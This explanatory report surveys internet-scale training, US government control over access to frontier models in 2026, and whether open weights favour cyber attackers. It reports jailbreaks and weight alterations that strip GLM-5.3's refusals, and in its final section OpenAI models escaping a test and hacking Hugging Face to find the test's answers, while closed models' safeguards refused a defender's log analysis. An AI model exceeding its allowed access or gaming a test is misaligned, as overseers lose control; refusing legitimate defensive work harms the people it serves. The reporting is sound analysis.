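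China also has its own chips. Zhang reports that Huawei announced support for K3 on its Ascend chips on the day Moonshot released the weights. This makes the finished model harder to control by restricting access to Nvidia's chips. It does not show that Moonshot could have trained K3 on Huawei's hardware, because training a model is harder than running one.

An export ban applies when a company ships a chip, so a developer that cannot buy one may still be able to rent it in a third country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that a government can restrict access to chips already installed abroad through the companies that operate them. An American president could in principle tell cloud companies to stop serving a particular customer anywhere in the world. That would close this loophole, but also give one government considerable power over who can use AI in other countries.

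### Why training needs fast connections

Training a model is harder to spread across locations than running one. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips have to share each small adjustment to the model's weights, called a step, several times a second. Developers therefore usually put the chips in one building and connect them with very fast cables.

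Home internet connections are far too slow to train a large model if participants exchange full updates at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years this way.

Google DeepMind researchers found a way to exchange updates much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, divide the work among several groups of chips, which they call workers:

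1. Every worker receives a copy of the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for a few hundred steps. Nobody exchanges anything during this time.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others.
4. The system averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model. This is the outer update.
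5. Every worker receives the updated model and starts again from step 2.

If θ is the shared set of weights, k is the number of workers and θᵢ is what worker i has after training alone, the average difference is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

and in the simplest version the new shared weights are θ − Δ. Suppose one weight starts at 10 and three workers change it to 9.5, 9 and 8.5. The average difference is 1, so the shared value becomes 9. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, a method that also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds.

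In a test of the method, eight workers trained a small model of 150 million weights, exchanging updates every 500 steps. The model predicted new text slightly better than one trained on the same amount of data with an exchange at every step. Its perplexity, for which lower is better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for the other model. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

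The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million weights. Adding workers also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates, from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), that going from one worker to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 workers, they would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

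### How much does less frequent exchange help?

A model with 72 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 gigabits. Sending a full copy at 100 megabits per second takes 11,520 seconds, or about 3.2 hours. If a worker sends a full set of weight differences every 500 steps, the delay averages 23 seconds per step.

That is still a lot when a step takes 40 seconds, as it did in Covenant-72B, a project that trained a model of this size over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project also compressed the updates. Out of every 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each, plus 12 bits for each one's position. The participant saved most of what it had not sent and added it to its next update, so small changes were delayed rather than lost.

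This method shrinks an update from 144 gigabytes to about 2, which takes 2.6 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. The Covenant participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, so the delay would average about 5 seconds per step.

Lidin and colleagues report an even better result. Participants spent 20 minutes on each round of training and 70 seconds on the exchange, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. They say no participant sent data faster than 110 megabits per second. But sending a 2-gigabyte update at that speed would take well over two minutes, rather than 70 seconds, and each participant also had to download everyone else's. The numbers would fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips separately. Either way, the result probably does not apply to an ordinary home connection.

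### What have people trained over the internet?

The table compares four of the largest known training runs of this kind. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text.

| Model and developer | Weights | Tokens | Approximate compute | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100 chips |
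| Consilience (first run), Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 70 participants over the whole run, open to anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, open to anyone |

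Covenant-72B is the most capable of the three decentrally trained models that Lidin and colleagues compared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience, which is no better than guessing. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests, including one of everyday common sense (84.3% against 80.6%).

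In March 2026, the largest run of this kind produced a model about as good as Llama 2, which Meta had released for free more than two and a half years earlier and which was not the best model even then. Covenant AI used only about half as much training text as Meta, but text collections had improved since Llama 2, and Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant AI organised the run on a blockchain that rewards contributors, which gives the project an interest in good results. Covenant AI published the weights, so others can repeat the tests.

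Participation was open, but each participant was supposed to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. On average, the system used updates from only 16.9 participants per round.

The participants also did not share control equally. Since anyone could join, a program called a validator checked whether each update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text, then chose which updates to use. It penalised participants who seemed to have copied someone else's work. Whoever ran the validator could have influenced what the model learned. Everyone exchanged files through one American company, Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the whole run by closing the accounts.

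Pluralis-8B came closer to letting ordinary people take part. According to *Agora* (2026), the company's own paper, each machine held only one part of the model and passed its results to the machine with the next part. A home computer could therefore contribute to a model too large for its memory. People joined and left throughout the 40-day run.

The computing power was modest, however. Spread over 40 days, 2.6 × 10²² operations come to about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ per second. About twenty H100 chips could match that rate at 40% of their maximum speed.

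*Agora* presents it as an advantage that no participant ever has all the weights, because the group can then own the model together. But such a model is not automatically open-weight, and participants who disagreed with the group's decisions could not take a copy and leave unless the group published the weights. Their protection would come from having a say in how the group runs the model, which is a different rung on the ladder of access.

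### How far could internet training go?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The most powerful active network, then training Covenant-72B, had about one three-hundredth of the effective speed of a leading data centre.

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. It calculates that stronger compression alone could have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times as large, using about 64 times as much compute. They would need to find that compute, and Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to estimate how much people might contribute.

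Volunteers for Folding@home used their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak, the network was fast enough to supply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what developers used to train GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation. Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment. The same investment in AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model.

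Bitcoin is a very optimistic comparison. Mining machines cannot train language models, so the figure only shows how much people will invest when a network pays them well. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained by thousands of strangers can earn enough to pay them. Volunteers may donate less computing power to a company's AI model than they did to medical research.

Since 2020, the compute used in the largest internet training runs has grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to catch up before the end of the decade. The two 2026 runs in the table do not show twentyfold growth, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience and Pluralis-8B used much less. Two runs are too few to show that growth has stopped,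 and a larger one may be under way.

Large companies can also use methods for training models across distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train models over the internet from big cloud companies that link several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart to get enough electricity. A company with private fibre-optic cables and identical chips would lose much less efficiency than a network of volunteers. Better methods could therefore help small developers train larger models without narrowing the gap between them and large companies.

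Training models over the internet could matter politically even if it doesn't produce the most advanced ones. A government that wanted to stop people from training models could find a few huge data centres far more easily than thousands of scattered machines. Epoch AI points out that this limits any regulation that relies on monitoring large data centres. Scattered training would protect people who fear an oppressive government, but it would also protect people who want to build dangerous models.

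Small developers may get further by improving an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. Contributors can generate attempts separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they exchange much less data. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2. The machines that generated attempts did about four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. The project could start from a capable model with 32 billion weights only because Alibaba had already trained and published it.

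## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

Several times in 2026, developers or the United States government did not let customers use frontier models they could easily afford. The reason was usually security, especially the newest models' ability to find software flaws. Most of the restrictions lasted only weeks, but a few officials and executives now had a say in who got the best models first.

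### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, in an initiative called Project Glasswing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws that the software's makers do not know about, and anyone who finds one can exploit it until it is fixed. CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that Anthropic wanted its partners to strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available.

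OpenAI ran a similar group, called Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Both companies chose the members themselves and often included major business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A company may generally choose whom it sells to, so a bank or software maker that Anthropic left out could ask to join but could not force Anthropic to admit it.

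### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a process with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities.
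2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Tom's Hardware reports that in May Trump abandoned a draft that set the review period at 90 days, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even with the shorter period, the public can wait more than 30 days for a model, because developers usually release it to everyone only after their partners have had it.

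Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. Another part of the order could widen access by directing agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few rural hospitals would have the influence to join a technology company's own list of partners.

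The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. Because the scheme is voluntary, a major developer could decline to take part, leaving its models unexamined.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June Anthropic also released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

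Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to separate foreigners from Americans, The Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic's other models kept working. A hospital laboratory in Ohio that relied on Fable 5 to search for drug side effects, for example, would have lost the model that evening, even if all its staff were American.

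According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

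Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult, watched for them and shut down successful attacks, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help it do this. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government had given it only verbal evidence to respond to. But if its account is right, the suspension removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

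In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some users, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

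According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the restored service would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### The trusted-partner list

While Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default but thought it the quickest way to a wider release. On 8 July the government approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

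On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models before everyone else. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle and writes that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now needed official approval. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

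The denial does not fully rebut the report, because an administration could decide who gets early access and still let the company set the public release date. With GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI changed its release plans because officials asked it to, and it widened access after they agreed. OpenAI treated their agreement as necessary, though officials may not have called it approval.

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials excluded open-weight models from it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the government to publish the document. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is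 an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read it in a preview that largely excluded open-source developers.

Secrecy of this kind favours established companies. A developer that knows the rules can plan its tests, launch date and contracts around them. A new company may learn that its model is covered only after it has promised the model to customers.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports widespread confusion, even among large companies, about who belonged to the trusted-partner programme, though it may have been "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, published *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare on 13 October. Conner (2026) lists basic facts that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it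 prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

Six days later Emil Michael, a senior defence official who also helps lead the White House's AI task force, made the threat behind the voluntary scheme more explicit. He said the government could use export controls and other powers against companies that did not cooperate, The Information reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He gave the June action against Anthropic as an example and mentioned limits on foreigners' use of software as another tool, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*.

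On 3 December the task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House announced dates only for the companies' duties, and none by which the government must publish how it chooses who gets early access.

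### Law, criteria and appeals

The executive order and the June directive rested on different legal powers. Just Security, a legal website, argued in June that Trump could not lawfully have used the order to impose mandatory licensing, because the order invokes no statute allowing it and Congress had passed no new one. Export law, by contrast, already let the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending controlled technology abroad. The department can also treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's employees.

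The directive formally restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the model from Americans too. In effect, the power to control exports also controlled domestic release.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider controls that establish users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey the next directive and keep serving Americans. Fewer American businesses would then complain, so a ban on foreigners might last much longer than 19 days.

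Nobody outside the government could check its decisions against a published standard. The benchmark was classified, and Tech Policy Press found no published criteria for choosing the approved organisations. It also saw no legal basis for the process, only official pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Fenwick points out that the government is a significant customer for many of these companies.

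Critics with very different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto system of involuntary approval as early as 26 June. The libertarian Cato Institute objects in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the executive can withdraw a model without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. It worries that a president could punish a company because its model seemed "too woke".

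The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, officials secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other party's. In the second, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. With an unpublished list, outsiders would struggle to find out if either had happened.

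The suspicion is stronger because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it asked for limits on the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The June directive may not have been retaliation, since the government restricted OpenAI's model soon afterwards and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. But the government published no reasons, so Anthropic's customers could not tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

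A company can sometimes turn to the courts, so Cato goes too far in saying it has no way to do so. In the supply-chain dispute, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, although an appeals court upheld another. Export controls are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under the act from the usual court review of agency action, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Most lawsuits would also take far longer than 19 days.

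A developer also could not easily sue the government for breaking the promise in Executive Order 14409 not to create a licence, because the final section says, as is usual in such orders, that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommended sharing the most capable systems among several institutions that could check one another. A trusted-partner list could do this, but only if it includes bodies independent of whoever draws it up. The order concerns cybersecurity, so it mentions agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities as possible users of covered models. It does not mention Congress, the courts or the press. If a president were misusing AI, these institutions would most need a system as good as the president's, but the president's own officials help choose who gets it first.

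### The security case

Restriction can still be the right decision. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the software that runs hospital ventilators. A manufacturer that gets the model a month before everyone else can fix the flaw and send out an update before criminals can use the model to look for it. The head start matters because many hospitals are slow to install updates. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access to new models could help agencies detect vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner. How much misuse such restrictions prevent overall depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

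Some secrecy also makes sense. If the NSA published its benchmark, hostile states would learn which kinds of attack it can measure, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. In an emergency, officials may have to act before they can hold a hearing. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against its models may have been legitimate. Later events also gave reason not to leave safety solely to developers. Cato mentions that OpenAI lost control of models, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

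These arguments justify some of the restrictions better than others. Defenders need time, which supports a delay, and some tests may need to stay secret, but neither is a reason to hide the rules for choosing partners. A ban by nationality is a poor way to give defenders a head start, because many maintainers of widely used software are not American. It makes more sense as a way to keep a model from foreign intelligence services, but a competent spy could probably use an American's account.

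The government could keep an emergency power to restrict models and still be held accountable for using it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and the possibility of a congressional override. Anthropic asks for a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Under either proposal, officials could have switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, but they would have had to defend the decision afterwards.

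### Delay and exclusion

Three of the main restrictions of 2026 ended fairly quickly.

| Model | Who restricted it | Who could still use it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Project Glasswing partners | About two months, until the public got Fable 5, a version of its successor with stronger limits |
| Claude Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | No customers | 19 days |
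| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners | About two weeks |

All three delays were shorter than the lag of about four months between open-weight models and the leaders. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a two-week head start lets users handle tasks 1.08 times as long as others can, and a 30-day head start raises that to 1.19 times. This hardly matters for most work, so a law firm that gets a better model in July instead of June loses very little.

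But a short delay that recurs with every model puts the public at a permanent disadvantage. Suppose the government gets each new model first, trusted partners get it 30 days later, and the public gets it 30 days after that. The public is then always two months behind the government, whose models can handle tasks 1.41 times as long. The same organisations would always have the first chance to find software flaws or trade on new information. A place on the early-access list may therefore be worth more than any single period of early access.

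Some exclusions have no end date. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad because they also block legitimate work. An independent security researcher who has had a Fable subscription since July may be at the same level of access as a Glasswing partner, but still lack the cyber abilities that the partner has with Mythos 5.

### What customers abroad could learn

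Foreign customers learned in June that an American agency could issue a directive ending their use of a leading model in one evening, without accusing them of anything. A second supplier would not necessarily have helped, because the same government can restrict both if both are American. Two weeks after the directive, GPT-5.6 was limited too.

In October the law firm Slaughter and May was still raising the question of access restrictions for organisations outside the United States (*Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). RANE warned that the administration's restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights less than four weeks after Fable 5 returned, and no US agency could switch off a copy that a foreign organisation had already installed on its own machines.

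American officials also saw this risk. Michael said he was somewhat worried that Chinese open models were coming to dominate even in the United States, because he considers their developers subject to the Chinese government's control. SBS reports that he would prefer American open models to compete with them, but he admitted that none had reached the frontier.

An organisation that holds the weights but rents the chips is less independent than one that owns its machines. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access to advanced American chips, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The rule was meant to close a gap in the export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. A Brazilian bank that rents American chips to run K3 is not the target, but it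 still depends on the US government's permission and would need its own hardware to end that dependence.

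## Does wide access give attackers more than it gives defenders?

Officials and developers restricted models in 2026 because they feared that attackers would use them. That fear is also the main objection to wide access, and the objection is strongest against open weights. A company can cut off a criminal who uses its API, but it cannot recall published weights or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse from releasing a highly cyber-capable model as "persistent and irreversible".

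The number of people with access matters too, because for some crimes one success is enough. If n people attempt an attack and each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If restrictions leave only 100 people able to try, it falls to 10%. If all 1,000 can try and a better model doubles each person's chance, it rises to 86%. A successful attack can therefore be likely even when almost everyone who attempts it fails. This could be the most important consideration for an engineered pandemic, but it hardly matters for ordinary fraud, since thousands of frauds succeed every day and one more changes little.

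### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the harm a new model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost none, because books and videos explain it too. Someone arguing against a model's release therefore needs to show that it gives dangerous answers and also compare it with search engines, textbooks, hired experts and existing models.

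How much someone gains from access to an advanced model depends on what they could already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) pointed out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models such as Mythos find. For them, the model adds speed more than ability. A criminal who could never have found the bugs gains much more, and even an expert becomes more dangerous if they can do a month's work in a day.

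Marginal risk can also mislead when developers assess one release at a time. Suppose each of ten successive open-weight models raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by 5% over its predecessor. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but together the ten raise expected harm by 63%.

Defenders also use the new model, so the harm they prevent has to be subtracted from the harm attackers cause. The balance between attack and defence describes whether an improvement in AI helps attackers or defenders more, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same in every field.

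### Why software and biology may differ

An attacker needs only one way into a computer system, while its defenders have to close them all. But software defenders also have advantages. They can inspect their code before anyone else sees it, and one engineer's repair can protect a billion phones at almost no extra cost. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the partners in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A repaired vulnerability is closed to every attacker, whatever model the attacker has. If repairs outpace new mistakes, better AI could eventually make software safer, although the years before that could be difficult for anyone who installs updates late.

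Dario Amodei fears that capable models might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case (Anthropic). His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Vaccines cannot be sent out like software updates, because manufacturers have to produce every dose and health workers have to deliver it. Governments can prepare some defences before they know which disease is coming, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of masks, but these also take years to install and pay for.

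Physical constraints slow attackers too, because a would-be bioterrorist needs a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. Experiments are needed to find out how much AI helps with the practical work.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The two sides argued publicly about this balance in a July 2026 letter defending open-weight AI and in Amodei's reply three days later. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories on 24 July and more than 270 by 3 August, according to an updated copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

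Amodei and the signatories agree on a good deal. Amodei accepts that open weights expand access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Neither side wants to ban open weights as a category, and both favour targeted measures against unlawful distillation. Amodei adds that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

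The signatories and Amodei disagree about who gains more. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find and fix more faults than one company can. They also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

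The signatories use cybersecurity as their example and Amodei uses biology, so both could be right, though neither offers measurements. Defenders could get capable models without anybody publishing weights, as the Glasswing partners did, so the signatories' argument works only if closed suppliers turn away defenders who need help.

The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means that a model reliably does what its developers intend). The tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. They would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

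Although waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, it is a poor rule for model weights, because thousands of people may have copies by the time harm is first demonstrated. But a test has no effect unless failing it has consequences, and the obvious consequence for an open-weight model is that the developer is barred from publishing it. Amodei's proposal could therefore keep the most capable open models off the internet, even though he rejects a general ban. It would also give the testers considerable power over who may publish.

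Both sides have money at stake. Besides Nvidia, the signatories include AMD, which also sells AI chips, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers, and companies such as Together AI, which host open models for a fee. Many other signatories buy AI and would like it to be cheap. OpenAI and Google are harder to classify. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that they still depend on selling closed models, as Anthropic does.

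Anthropic loses customers when a free model is good enough. Amodei also asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He says protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from outside both camps.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on 25 August (noze's *GLM-5.3*).

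Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Kumari (2026) summarises the main results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. One benchmark measures whether a model can turn flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On Anthropic's own set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos in 6%, while Kimi K3 solved none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

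The researchers also worked alongside the model. In one day-long session, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack from them, while a researcher spent less than an hour supervising. The team reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of the model built an attack from flaws that were already public. This took eight hours and cost $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

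GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques overcame its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They report that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. When the team altered GLM-5.3's weights, its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 2% and 3% on two of three benchmarks, and it kept most of its general scientific ability. Other developers published altered versions within days of the model's launch.

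Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had an obvious interest in such findings, but others have broadly confirmed GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the American frontier. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks, each with many dependent stages. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). GLM-5.3 was thus close to Mythos on some tasks and probably well behind the newest closed models on long attacks.

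Some scores may also be unreliable because models can recall code from their training. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memorisation could also have helped with the known Chrome flaws, but not with the previously unknown ones. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it may affect absolute scores more than comparisons with those models.

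Tom's Hardware plays down the finding on safeguards because altered open-weight models are common and security teams use them to simulate attacks. That makes the finding unsurprising, but not harmless. Tom's Hardware also objects that running such a model at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, about a ninth of Kimi K3's. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 320 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight H100 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, renting that server would cost $24 an hour. That would deter a casual attacker but not an organised gang, although the cloud company might notice what the gang was doing.

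None of these tests can show how much crime GLM-5.3 will cause. Anthropic's testers were security researchers who could recognise a promising result, and they worked in isolated environments where nobody was defending the target. Estimating marginal risk would also require knowing what the same people could have done in the same time with other tools.

### Hugging Face's defence

An earlier Z.ai model, GLM 5.2, had already helped Hugging Face investigate an attack. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to OpenAI, the models had gained internet access during a test and were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct what the models had done (SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2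 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*).

Hugging Face's staff first sent the logs to closed frontier models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. In a report quoted by The Stack, it said a second benefit of doing so was keeping the attacker's data in-house.

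The signatories' argument holds in this case, because closed suppliers did turn away a defender. The case also counts against assuming that closed models are safe, because the intruders were closed models being tested by their own developer. The defenders needed a model that was good enough and would not refuse the task, but it did not have to be the best in the world.

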